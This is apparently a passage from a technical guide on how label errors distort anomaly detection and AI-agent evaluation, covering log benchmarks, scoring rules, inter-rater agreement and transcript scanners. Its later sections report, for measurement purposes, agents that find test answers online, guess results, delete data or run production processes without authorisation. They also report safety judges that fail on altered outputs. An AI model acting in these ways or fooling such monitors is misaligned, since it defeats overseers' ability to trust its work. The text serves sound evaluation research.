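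He trained a neural network to tell the two groups apart, relabelled unknown lines as normal if they resembled the normal ones, and then retrained it. With ten seconds on either side, the network found 99.9 percent of Thunderbird's abnormal lines with almost no false labels. Six older methods trained on the same two groups had a precision of 7 to 13 percent, about what they would have scored by copying the window labels.

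This result is encouraging for rough failure times, but the test was easier than the warehouse would be. Wittkopp built his windows around the abnormal lines, so every window contained at least one. Thunderbird's abnormal lines are also very repetitive. After his software replaced numbers and codes with placeholders, only 21 different texts remained from the 226,287 lines. On the log of a third machine, Spirit, the method missed 21 percent of the abnormal lines when the windows extended 20 seconds either side.

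### Public log datasets and their units

Researchers test most log detectors on the same few public datasets, whose labels apply to different units. HDFS is the log of the Hadoop Distributed File System, which splits large files into blocks stored across many machines. Hadoop experts labelled each block as normal or anomalous, and every line about a block carries its identifier. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, count 575,061 blocks, averaging 19.4 lines each, of which 2.93 percent are anomalous. The labels don't show which lines were abnormal. *Speed and Performance of Parserless and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods* (2023) points out that nobody can therefore count the normal lines in HDFS.

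BGL and Thunderbird have labels on individual lines but no identifier that groups lines into jobs. *Speed and Performance of Parserless and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods* argues for judging such logs line by line, the most detailed level available. Most researchers instead split them into windows and call a window anomalous if any line in it is. *ContraLog* (2026), for instance, uses windows of 60 seconds with at most 256 lines, so a window can be labelled anomalous when 255 of its 256 lines are normal.

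The choice of unit changes how common failures appear to be. In BGL, 7.3 percent of the lines are abnormal. Xiao and colleagues cut the same log into 100-line windows, and 10.1 percent of the windows contain at least one abnormal line. If the abnormal lines had been scattered at random, practically every window would have contained one. But they come in bursts, and an anomalous window contains about 73 of them on average. An analyst who treats BGL's 348,460 abnormal lines as separate failures will be far too confident.

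A comparison can be invalid if the unit tested differs from the unit labelled. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) gave language models five consecutive log lines at a time and asked whether something was wrong. They used this format for four datasets, including BGL, Thunderbird and HDFS. It suits BGL and Thunderbird, where each line has its own label. In HDFS, the labels apply to blocks, and lines about one block can be far apart, with lines about other blocks between them. A five-line window may therefore contain only some of a failed block's lines, mixed with lines about healthy blocks, and it isn't clear how to label that window.

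Patel and colleagues measured F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

When the models also saw three similar incidents with their correct labels, they scored 0.92 to 0.94 on BGL. On HDFS, no combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.687. Half of the test incidents were anomalous, so a program that always answered "anomaly" would score 0.667. Patel and colleagues attribute the low HDFS scores to the mismatch. This is plausible, but they did not test it by running the models on whole blocks.

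One remedy is to split the log into whatever windows the detector needs, then combine the results into one prediction for each labelled unit. *Improving log-based anomaly detection through learned adaptive filter* (2025) counts an HDFS block as anomalous if the detector flags any of its windows. This scores the detector on the right unit, but false alarms accumulate. An average block yields about four five-line windows, so a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy windows will wrongly flag about 4 percent of healthy blocks. That is higher than the percentage of blocks that are anomalous.

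### What the labels in these datasets mean

The line labels in BGL and Thunderbird mark alerts, which are weaker evidence than failures. Both logs come from the collection in which Oliner and Stearley found that most logs lacked operational context, so a message that a technician provoked during maintenance probably has the same label as an identical message from a real fault. Wittkopp makes a related point about the severity that programmers assign to messages, such as "warning" or "error": whether an error matters depends on when it happens, and one that is routine at night may be serious at the busiest hour.

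Abnormal labels are also unevenly spread over time. The first million lines of Wittkopp's Thunderbird sample contain 26 abnormal lines, and the next four million contain 226,261. In BGL, nearly a quarter of the first fifth of the log is abnormal.

Many recent detectors look for anomalies in the order of events, a trend that Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) describe in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*. HDFS is a poor test of whether they can do this. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a simple method that counted the messages of each type in a block and ignored their order did almost as well on a random sample of blocks as a neural network that processed the messages in sequence.

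People disagree even about what type a log message belongs to. Programs called log parsers sort lines into types by separating the fixed words from the changing values, and researchers score the parsers against types that people assigned by hand. *A Story About Cohesion and Separation* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared four sets of rules for correcting these hand-made types. On the log of OpenStack, a cloud-computing system, one parser's accuracy was more than twice as high under the most favourable set as under the least favourable. The best parser for a dataset could also change with the rules.

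### Seventy faults in half-hour windows

Datasets for finding the causes of failures need more detailed labels, which can go wrong in more ways. OpenRCA is a public benchmark in which an AI system must name the faulty component, the reason and the starting time of a failure from half an hour of a computer system's measurements, logs and request traces. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, audited all 70 cases from one of OpenRCA's systems, a simulated online shop. They checked the structure of the labels but not whether the stated causes were true.

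A service in such a shop, for example the checkout, may run as several identical copies, each in its own software container. In 25 of the 70 cases, the label names a whole service as the faulty component but gives a reason that applies to a container. In another case, the label names the component "frontend", while the measurements list it under names such as "frontend-0", so a program that looks up the label's name there finds nothing.

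These naming problems affect scores. Gopal and Krishnan tested another team's AI agent, which often gave the name of a service when the label was for one particular copy of it. The agent identified the labelled component in 8 of the 70 cases, or in 14 when they ignored the copy number in both the answer and the label.

The half-hour windows also caused problems because they were longer than the median gap of 26.6 minutes between the benchmark's deliberately created faults. In 26 of the 70 cases, the window contains a second labelled fault, and traces of an earlier fault often run into the start of the next window.

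Gopal and Krishnan saw the probable effect in their own agent, which was instructed to prefer the anomaly that started earliest. In 78 cases from a second copy of the shop, 53 percent of the starting times it gave fell exactly on the edge of a window, where no fault could have started. After they deleted the instruction, that share fell to 15 percent, the median error in the starting time fell from 700 seconds to 34, and the number of completely correct answers rose from 11 to 19. They suspect the agent had been picking up the remains of the previous fault, but they haven't tested this, and the comparison rests on one run of each version. A dataset with gaps of several hours between faults would avoid the problem. Where the faults are real, analysts can at least mark the windows that overlap another known event.

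### Splitting the data for training and testing

A detector's score also depends on which labelled units it saw in training. The stoppage after R-117's collision spans 30 ten-second windows, and a random 70/30 split would put about 21 of them in the training set and nine in the test set. The detector can then recognise the test windows as part of a stoppage it has already seen, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would detect the next collision. Analysts can prevent this by keeping all windows from one event, or one robot, on the same side of the split.

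Xiao and colleagues measured how much this matters in the public datasets by running six detectors with fixed settings on different splits of the data. For HDFS, they compared a random split with a grouped one, which keeps blocks with the same counts of each message type on the same side of the split. They cut BGL into 100-line windows and compared a random split with a chronological one, in which the detectors are trained on the first 70 percent of the log and tested on the rest.

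The main measure was average precision, which is 1 if a detector ranks every anomalous unit above every normal one. A random ranking scores about the same as the proportion of units that are anomalous. Three of the detectors use counts of message types, one uses the order of the types, and two use the words in the messages.

| Detector | HDFS, random | HDFS, grouped | BGL, random | BGL, chronological |
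|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, logistic regression | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Counts, random forest | 1.000 | 0.743 | 0.998 | 0.388 |
| Counts, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Order, neural network | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Words, logistic regression | 0.982 | 0.725 | 0.916 | 0.205 |
| Words, XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, while random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees. On HDFS, logistic regression on counts is second-worst under the random split and best under the grouped split. On BGL, XGBoost on words is third under the random split and clearly best on later data. Someone choosing a detector from the random-split columns would have had almost no basis for the choice and might well have picked the wrong one.

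Scores on random splits are high because the logs are repetitive. In one random split, 99.95 percent of the HDFS test blocks and 88 percent of the BGL test windows had the same message counts as an example in the training set. In the later part of BGL, 55.5 percent of the anomalous windows include at least one message type that had not appeared before the cutoff.

The grouped HDFS scores varied widely across the five random assignments of groups, with standard deviations from 0.10 to 0.24, so the order of the middle detectors is uncertain. On BGL, the detectors under the random split had access to the unlabelled message types from the whole log. When Xiao and colleagues gave the best chronological detector the same access, its score rose from 0.676 to 0.796, so the passage of time does not explain the whole drop. The ranking of detectors can also depend on the cutoff date. When Xiao and colleagues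 repeated the chronological test at four cutoffs, XGBoost on counts beat XGBoost on words at the earliest, by 0.902 to 0.838, but lost at the other three.

The right split depends on where a company will use the detector. One that will run it on next month's log from the same machines should test it on later data, at several cutoffs, while one that will install it in a new warehouse should hold out whole warehouses. The grouped HDFS test is harder than everyday use on the same system, where most blocks would follow a familiar pattern, but it gives a better idea of how well a detector handles a new kind of failure.

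### Point adjustment

The scoring rule can undo careful choices of window and unit. Researchers who look for anomalies in time series, such as the current in a robot's motor, often use a rule called *point adjustment*. If the detector flags at least one record in a labelled stretch, the rule counts every record in that stretch as detected. It still counts each false alarm outside the stretch separately. The rationale is that an engineer needs only one alarm to check the robot, so a detector shouldn't lose credit for missing the rest of the stoppage.

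The trouble is that a detector that flags records at random can easily hit a long stretch once. The chance that it does so is

chance of a hit = 1 − (1 − q)ᴸ

where q is the share of records it flags and L is the number of records in the stretch. Take one day of R-117's log, with 288,000 records and one stoppage of 3,000, and a program that flags one record in a thousand at random. It has a 95 percent chance of hitting the stoppage at least once, and it raises about 285 false alarms elsewhere. Without adjustment it would find about three of the 3,000 records and have an F1 of 0.002. With adjustment, a single hit earns it all 3,000. Its precision becomes 3,000 / 3,285, or 91 percent, its sensitivity is 100 percent and its F1 is 0.95.

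Wide label windows inflate the adjusted F1 further. If the analyst has labelled the 36,000 records within half an hour of the reported time, only 8 percent of those labels are correct. A program that flags one record in 10,000 at random still has a 97 percent chance of a hit, with about 25 false alarms, and a hit gives it an adjusted F1 above 0.999. With ten-second windows, the stoppage is only 30 units long, and a random program has to flag nearly a tenth of the day to have a 95 percent chance of hitting it. Its adjusted F1 is then about 0.18. The number of units in an event can therefore affect the score more than the detector's accuracy does.

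Critics of the rule have suggested several replacements. The mildest keeps the adjustment but applies it only if the detector flags at least a set share of the stretch, such as 20 percent. The random program would need 600 hits in the stoppage and would get about three on average. A good detector that raises one prompt alarm and then stops also fails, so the threshold penalises the behaviour that point adjustment was meant to credit.

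Another option is to give credit only for alarms raised soon after the event begins. With a 30-second limit, the random program's chance of a hit falls from 95 to 26 percent. This suits cases where a late alarm is useless, but it requires an accurate start time, which written reports rarely include.

Counting events is usually better for labels made from incident reports. The stoppage counts as one event, found or missed, and each separate false alarm counts once. The random program then has one correct alarm and 285 false ones, a precision of about 0.3 percent, while the detector with a single prompt alarm gets a perfect score. The analyst has to decide in advance how close together two alarms must be to count as one. Other measures use the time between each alarm and the nearest event, so an alarm a minute early is penalized less than one three hours away.

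Running a random detector under the same rule takes a few minutes, and any published result should report its score next to the real detector's. If a program that flags records at random scores 0.95, a score of 0.96 is no evidence that a detector works.

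## Measuring how often the labels are wrong

People, text rules and language models all mislabel some units. To estimate how often, analysts give a sample of units reference labels and compare these with the labels in the dataset.

### Writing the rubric

A rubric is a written procedure for deciding which label a unit gets. "Did the robot hit something?" is too vague, because a robot touches a pallet every time it picks one up. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a general question like this, reading examples to find the confusing cases, and turning the question into conditions a unit must meet.

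In τ-Bench Airline, an AI agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. One rubric for deciding whether a failed run was the fault of the test or the agent is a series of questions in a fixed order. The labeller first checks whether the agent clearly broke the airline's written policy, then whether it ignored what the customer asked for. If the agent did either, the labeller stops there and doesn't count the run as a fault in the test. Otherwise, the labeller looks for a mistake in the test, such as an answer key that contradicts the policy.

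When a language model does the labelling, Dubois and colleagues advise putting every definition and example in the rubric and using the rest of the model's instructions only to explain the procedure. Otherwise the model may follow rules that the human labellers never read, and comparing its labels with theirs will measure the difference between two definitions. They also suggest asking the model to explain its decision and cite the relevant lines before grading, because models used this way sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript.

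Analysts usually improve a rubric by reading its mistakes and rewording it, so the final check needs transcripts that nobody used for the rewording.

A high score on that check doesn't show that the definition is right, because the scanner and the person can both leave out the same cases. In the test of refusals by Dubois and colleagues, a scanner reached an F1 of 0.998 against a team researcher's labels before the team widened its definition to include agents that gave up.

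### Labelling blind

People label differently when they know which answer to expect. Dubois and colleagues say that labellers should ideally know neither the scanner's output nor the result the researchers expect, and that researchers who check their own scanner should shuffle the sample. A labeller who reads 50 flagged transcripts in a row will start to expect a problem in each one, and may stop looking for problems after reading 50 unflagged ones. In the warehouse, the person making the reference labels could watch camera footage of R-117's hard stops in random order, without knowing which ones staff had reported.

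One careful labeller is enough for a plain fact, such as whether a command succeeded, and a short program can often check it instead. Judgements such as how harmful an answer was need several people, who should label separately before they discuss anything.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two annotators read the same 200 incident reports and mark those in which a robot touched a person.

| | Second annotator marks | Second annotator rejects | Total |
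|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator marks | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First annotator rejects | 4 | 186 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

They agree on 192 of the 200 reports, or 96 percent. However, each of them rejects 95 percent of the reports, so they would agree on most of them even if they marked reports at random. The chance that both would mark a report is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance that both would reject it is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Together that makes 90.5 percent agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got from there towards perfect agreement:

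kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

The table shows the problem more directly. When one annotator marks a report, the other marks it only six times out of ten.

Kappa can be higher even when raw agreement is lower. Kirgis and colleagues looked for faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline and discovered afterwards that a team at Amazon had already done the same. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, or 82 percent. But each team had flagged about half of the tasks, so chance agreement was only 50 percent, and kappa is 0.64.

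Kappa therefore depends on how common the event is. If the two annotators had agreed on 96 percent of the reports and each had marked half of them, kappa would be 0.92. Comparing kappas from datasets with very different prevalence is misleading. The actual estimate is also rough because each annotator marked only ten reports, and its 95 percent interval is about 0.29 to 0.86.

The eight disagreements are more useful than the kappa score. If most of them involve a robot that touched someone's coat, the rubric needs a sentence about clothing, and the annotators should try the revised rubric on new reports. Kappa can't show which annotator is right, and two annotators who share a misunderstanding will score very well.

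### Sampling when events are rare

A random sample of 500 robot-days would contain one or two collisions on average, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Analysts therefore read more of the units likely to contain an event and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts. People read 50 of the flagged transcripts and find a real incident in 30. They also read 50 of the 900 unflagged transcripts and find an incident in one.

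| | Transcripts | Read | Real incidents found | Each one read stands for | Estimated real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 50 | 1 | 18 | 18 |

People read half of the flagged transcripts but only one in 18 of the others, so the sample must be weighted to estimate the scanner's sensitivity. The scanner flagged 30 of the 31 real incidents in the sample, or 97 percent. Each incident it found counts as two, and the one it missed counts as 18, so the estimated sensitivity is 60 / (60 + 18), or 77 percent. This correction, called *inverse-probability weighting*, weights each transcript by one divided by its chance of being read. It raises specificity from 71 to 96 percent. Precision stays at 60 percent because it depends only on the flagged transcripts, which all have the same weight.

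The weighted figure is right on average but very uncertain, because it depends on a single transcript. Finding one incident in 50 unflagged transcripts is compatible with a true share of 0.05 to 10.6 percent. The scanner may have missed up to 96 incidents, so its sensitivity could be anywhere between 38 and 99 percent. If people had read 200 unflagged transcripts and found four incidents, the estimate would still be 77 percent, but the range would narrow to about 57 to 92 percent. Extra reading time usually improves the estimate most when it is spent on unflagged transcripts.

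Every unit needs some chance of being read. For rare behaviour, Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broad scanner and then reading what it flags. If the target is cheating by web search, for instance, the scanner could flag all internet use. This is a good way to collect examples, but if researchers read nothing that the scanner didn't flag, they can't tell what it missed.

Studies often check only the units that were flagged. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a language-model tool to look for instruction violations, shortcuts and four other kinds of behaviour in 1,634 transcripts. They validated it by reading a sample of the transcripts it had flagged, which measures precision but not sensitivity. That is enough for some findings, such as the eight cases in which an agent found the answer to a test question online, because a reader can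 confirm each one in the transcript. They also report that agents met an obstacle, such as a crashing browser, in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks, but the true share could be higher if the tool missed some.

### Four flaws in tests of AI agents

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole procedure in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They examined whether scanners could find four kinds of flaw in benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems.

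| Flaw | Example | Transcripts people reviewed | Transcripts where people found the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | The task asks for the labels in a graph, and the code that draws the graph contains them | 333 | 62 |
| Tool failure | A website or program that the task requires doesn't work | 167 | 10 |
| Ambiguous answer format | The scoring rejects "light blue" because the key says "blue" | 163 | 20 |
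| Guessing | An agent reports a p-value as "<0.05" without doing the analysis | 79 | 19 |

There were 742 reviews, counting each flaw separately. Reviewers graded each transcript from 0 to 3. A 1 meant ambiguous evidence of the flaw, a 2 meant a clear flaw that didn't seem to affect the result, and a 3 meant a flaw that changed whether the agent passed. Mohl and colleagues counted grades of 2 and 3 as positive. In an earlier set of transcripts, also counting grades of 1 would have lowered the specificity of one answer-access scanner from 93 to 77 percent.

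They built the scanners on 770 transcripts that five people had graded without any scanner output, plus transcripts with deliberately created flaws. They then froze the scanners and ran them on new transcripts, some from benchmarks they hadn't used before. In each benchmark they aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts, and they weighted the results as in the example above. Each scanner ran on two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with identical instructions.

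| Flaw | Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 0.50 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% | 0.50 |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 89% | 0.27 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 92% | 0.14 |
| Ambiguous answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 97% | 0.30 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 89% | 0.37 |
| Guessing | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 86% | 0.74 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 94% | 0.54 |

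Weighting changed some of these numbers greatly. GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 transcripts in which people found an ambiguous format, so its raw sensitivity was 70 percent. Its weighted sensitivity was 25 percent, with an interval from 13 to 51 percent, because the six transcripts it missed represented many unread ones.

The F1 scores range from 0.14 to 0.74, but much of that variation reflects how common each flaw was. GPT-5.4's sensitivity, specificity and precision for tool failures imply that only about 3 percent of the transcripts contained one, so false alarms outnumbered correct detections by about five to one. If 30 percent had contained one, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given an F1 of 0.74, matching the best score in the table. Someone choosing a scanner for a new benchmark should use sensitivity and specificity to calculate the F1 for the prevalence they expect.

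The scanners often went wrong because they lacked context. In CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published research, setting up the software is part of the task. GPT-5.4 frequently labelled setup difficulties as tool failures, but Sonnet 4.6 didn't. In a simulated conversation with customer service, GPT-5.4 mistook an ordinary message containing an order number for a leaked answer and graded it 3. Sonnet 4.6 and the human reviewer graded it 0.

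For tool failures, the weighted kappa between the two models was 0.18. This version of kappa counts large disagreements more heavily, so a grade of 0 against a 3 weighs nine times as much as a 0 against a 1. In a less rigorous check on answer access, repeated runs of GPT-5.4 agreed with each other at 0.74. Flagging a transcript whenever either model flagged it raised sensitivity to between 61 and 93 percent, depending on the flaw, and lowered specificity to between 80 and 87 percent, which is reasonable if people check every flag.

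### How many transcripts to read

Mohl and colleagues also worked out sample sizes for three purposes. Suppose somebody wants to show that a flaw affects fewer than 5 percent of transcripts. If a share p of the transcripts has the flaw and the reader's sensitivity is s, the chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is (1 − s × p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s × p)

A perfect reader needs 59 transcripts, a reader with 80 percent sensitivity needs about 75, and a scanner with 50 percent sensitivity needs about 120. These figures assume that people check every flag, so that no false alarms remain. For a limit of 2.5 percent, Mohl and colleagues also give 199 transcripts for the scanner and 99 for the perfect reader, but the formula gives 239 and 119. Their figures match a limit of 3 percent.

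It takes about 200 transcripts to estimate how common a flaw is. With that many, the margin of error is at most five percentage points if the flaw affects fewer than 10 percent of transcripts, and about eight if it affects 40 percent.

Sensitivity takes the most reading to measure because only transcripts that really have the flaw count towards it. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 of them, which gives a margin of error of 8.5 percentage points for a scanner with a sensitivity of 85 percent. If one transcript in ten has the flaw, someone has to read about 1,000 to find 100. Even with their enriched sample, they found only 10 to 62 per flaw, so their intervals are wide. For example, the interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity to tool failures runs from 42 to 100 percent.

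### Reviewers who had the scanner's answer

The people labelling the data could read the scanner's output for the 742 test reviews but not for the development set. A flag with a quoted line makes a flaw easy to find, while a review with no flag is easy to pass over without a close look. Both effects would make the scanner look better than it is.

The published figures are consistent with the suspicion that the scanner's output swayed the reviewers. Weighted kappa between people and scanners was higher on the test set than on the development set in seven of the eight combinations of flaw and model. For GPT-5.4 and ambiguous formats, it rose from 0.19 to 0.74. One would normally expect it to fall, since Mohl and colleagues had tuned the scanners on the development set. But the test set also included different benchmarks and had a larger share of flagged transcripts, and either difference could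 have raised kappa.

Mohl and colleagues warn against treating the human grades as definitive. The transcripts were long and full of code, so reviewers may have missed flaws. They also reasonably disagreed about what counts as a flaw, and settled unclear cases by discussion. In one transcript, an agent used a secret key it had apparently memorized from its training data, and neither the reviewer nor the scanners gave a clear answer on whether this was a flaw or fair use of public knowledge. The paper suggests that a scanner tuned to one benchmark might find flaws better than people do.

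### Failures inserted on purpose

Another way to get reference labels is to insert known failures into logs. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety company Apollo Research, describes a test on 2,904 transcripts made by inserting failures into real sessions of AI coding agents. The failures included exposed passwords, ignored instructions and unauthorised deletions. Sixteen language models then scored the severity of each transcript from 1 to 10. They received the rubric for the relevant kind of failure but were not told what Apollo had inserted or where.

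The reference scores came from a longer process in which several models, given the details of the inserted failure, reviewed and corrected each other's scores. Apollo Research adjusted the process until its staff agreed with 99 of 100 scores they checked by hand.

Some models scored consistently higher than others. In one transcript, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process, changing live data in ways that were hard to reverse. In another, an agent saved a website token to a file, correctly noting that tokens of that type are public by design.

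| Model | Unauthorised production run | Public website token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |

If a company reviews every transcript that scores 7 or more, GPT-5.5 correctly flags the production run but raises a false alarm about the token. The three Claude models flag neither. However, Opus 4.8 was the best single model at ranking the transcripts by severity, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference, where 1 means an identical order. It would probably do much better with a lower cutoff. Analysts should use a validation sample to choose a cutoff for each model, and repeat this when they change the model.

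Models from one company also tended to make the same mistakes. The rank correlation between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 was 0.93, higher than that of any model with the reference. The errors of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.76. Agreement between two related models is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. Averaging scores from several runs of one model reduces random variation but leaves the model's bias. Averaging scores from different companies' models worked better, though even the best combination gave only a slight improvement. Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 reached a correlation of 0.91 with the reference, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Apollo picked these combinations using the same data on which it scored them, so they may do a little worse on other data.

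Apollo points out that this method is partly circular, because models produced the reference scores and a model does well by agreeing with them. If the reference process and the model under test make the same mistake, the mistake counts as a correct answer. The hand check of 100 cases helps, but people who review a finished score are more likely to accept it than to arrive at the same number on their own.

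Inserting failures is useful because analysts know about them even if no reader would notice them. But an inserted failure may leave no evidence in the transcript. When Mohl and colleagues gave agents the solution to a task in hidden instructions, the agents often did the work themselves anyway, and sometimes failed with their own solution. The transcripts rarely showed that the agents had the answer. When the instructions told agents to reveal it, the scanners flagged almost every transcript, but few agents in real use would be so open. Sensitivity to inserted failures can therefore be much higher or lower than sensitivity to real ones. The experimenter also chooses how often inserted failures occur, so precision on such a dataset is a poor guide to precision in use.

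### Error rates that change with the text

A scanner's error rate can vary with the text it labels. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested safety judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's output is harmful. Small changes, such as a different writing style, added up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed on the same dataset. When the researchers altered outputs specifically to fool the judges, some judges labelled every harmful output safe.

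The agent's behaviour also affects how many transcripts are flagged. Mohl and colleagues found that scanners were more likely to flag a transcript if the agent tried to get around the task, for example by guessing, than if it worked in good faith. Two agents could therefore produce very different numbers of flags on the same flawed test.

A sensitivity measured on one agent's transcripts may be wrong for another agent, or for a later version of the same one. Analysts who want to compare two agents need a validation sample from each to check for differential error.

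### Whether people's labels are the truth

Kirgis and colleagues want people to check every scanner on transcripts that weren't used to write its rubric. They consider the objection that each judge would then need another judge, endlessly, and reply that reading a transcript for one specific behaviour is much easier than doing the task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a good reader. This is plausible for behaviour that the transcript shows clearly, but Mohl's results for tool failures show that it doesn't always hold.

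Data from Kirgis and colleagues shows the limits of human labels. Compared with their manual labels for the 50 airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised nine false alarms, but the team at Amazon had also flagged four of those nine tasks. Compared with Amazon's labels, Sonnet 4.5 found all 24 faulty tasks and raised a different set of nine false alarms. The labels from Kirgis and colleagues also weren't blind, because they started from a list that language models had produced and then checked it by hand.

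When a record can establish a fact, such as whether an agent deleted a file, it should override both human and model labels. The state of the disk after the run is better evidence than anyone's reading of the transcript. People need to judge what counts as a flaw and how serious it is, because the rubric reflects what people care about. Human labels alone are a weak reference for events that are hard to spot in a long transcript, and a scanner's flags are useful for deciding where to look again.

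Analysts often label a sample blind, compare their labels with the scanner's, and re-examine only the disagreements. With a yes-or-no label, every correction then changes their label to match the scanner's, so the scanner's score can only rise. Suppose that re-examining the 20 false alarms in the sample of 100 transcripts shows that five were real incidents. The estimated sensitivity rises from 77 to 80 percent. If the analysts also re-read the 49 unflagged transcripts they had judged harmless and find one more incident, the estimate falls to 66 percent.

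## How label errors distort failure rates and comparisons

Take 10,000 transcripts of an AI agent, 100 of which contain an incident, so that the true incident rate is 1 percent. A scanner labels all of them with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.84, which Mohl and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 when it looked for agents with access to the answer. The scanner flags 70 of the 100 incidents. It also flags 16 percent of the 9,900 harmless transcripts, which adds another 1,584. The measured rate is therefore 1,654 in 10,000, or 16.5 percent. In general:

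measured rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

For an agent with a true rate of 10 percent, the formula gives 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.16 = 21.4 percent. This agent causes incidents ten times as often as the other, but their measured rates, 21.4 and 16.5 percent, look fairly similar. An agent that never caused an incident would still have a measured rate of 16 percent.

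### Rates that come out too high or too low

Missed incidents lower the measured rate and false alarms raise it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the prevalence at which the two kinds of error cancel out:

balance point = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

The scanner's measured rate is too high if fewer than about 35 percent (0.16 / 0.46) of transcripts contain an incident. Serious incidents are usually much rarer than that, so a scanner with modest specificity will nearly always overstate their rate.

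Incident reports tend to have the opposite problem, because people often fail to report a collision but seldom report one that never happened. In the warehouse example, the labels had a sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of 99.94 percent, so the balance point was about 0.11 percent. The true rate was 0.33 percent of robot-days, and the measured rate was 0.22 percent. If a second warehouse had the same true rate but used the scanner, its measured rate would be 16.2 percent, more than 70 times the first warehouse's.

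Label errors also affect safety limits. Suppose a company wants to show that an agent fails in less than 5 percent of runs. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to the limit. With the scanner, an agent that fails in exactly 5 percent of runs has a measured rate of 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.16 = 18.7 percent, so the company should compare its result with 18.7 percent. In practice the threshold has to be a little lower, because the company knows the scanner's sensitivity and specificity only from a small human-labelled sample. If it kept the threshold at 5 percent, even an agent that never failed would be rejected, because its measured rate would be 16 percent. If the company kept that threshold but used reports that covered half of the incidents and contained no false ones, an agent that failed in 8 percent of runs would pass with a measured rate of 4 percent.

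### How differences shrink

If the labels have the same sensitivity and specificity for two systems, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

measured difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The factor is 0.70 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.54 for the scanner, so a true difference of nine percentage points is measured as 4.9 points. Perfect labels have a factor of 1. Labels assigned by coin toss have a factor of 0, because the coin marks half of the incidents and half of the harmless runs.

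A smaller difference takes more runs to detect. By the usual approximation, analysts with perfect labels need about 100 runs of each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1 and 10 percent. With the scanner they need about 1,000, because the measured gap is smaller and the false alarms add random variation.

Label errors also make improvements hard to see. If a developer halves an agent's incident rate from 2 to 1 percent, the measured rate falls only from 17.1 to 16.5 percent, and the developer could easily conclude that the work had achieved nothing.

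### Are noisy labels good enough for ranking?

Noisy labels can still show which of two systems is safer if they have the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems, and those two values sum to more than one. The measured difference in failure rates is then smaller than the true difference but has the same sign, so with enough runs the safer system will come out ahead. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) treats equal error as the benign case for the same reason. It also notes that running more tasks reduces random variation but not systematic errors in the labels.

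Equal error rates are a strong assumption. In the following invented example, agent B works on longer tasks than agent A, and the scanner misses more incidents in B's long transcripts.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True incident rate | 8% | 12% |
| Scanner's sensitivity | 85% | 40% |
| Scanner's specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Measured incident rate | 11.4% | 9.2% |

Agent B has 50% more incidents than agent A but looks safer by 2.2 points. With 500 runs of each agent, that gap is only slightly larger than its standard error, and a careful analyst would call the result a tie. With 10,000 runs of each, it is about five times the standard error, so the extra data makes the analyst confident in the wrong ranking.

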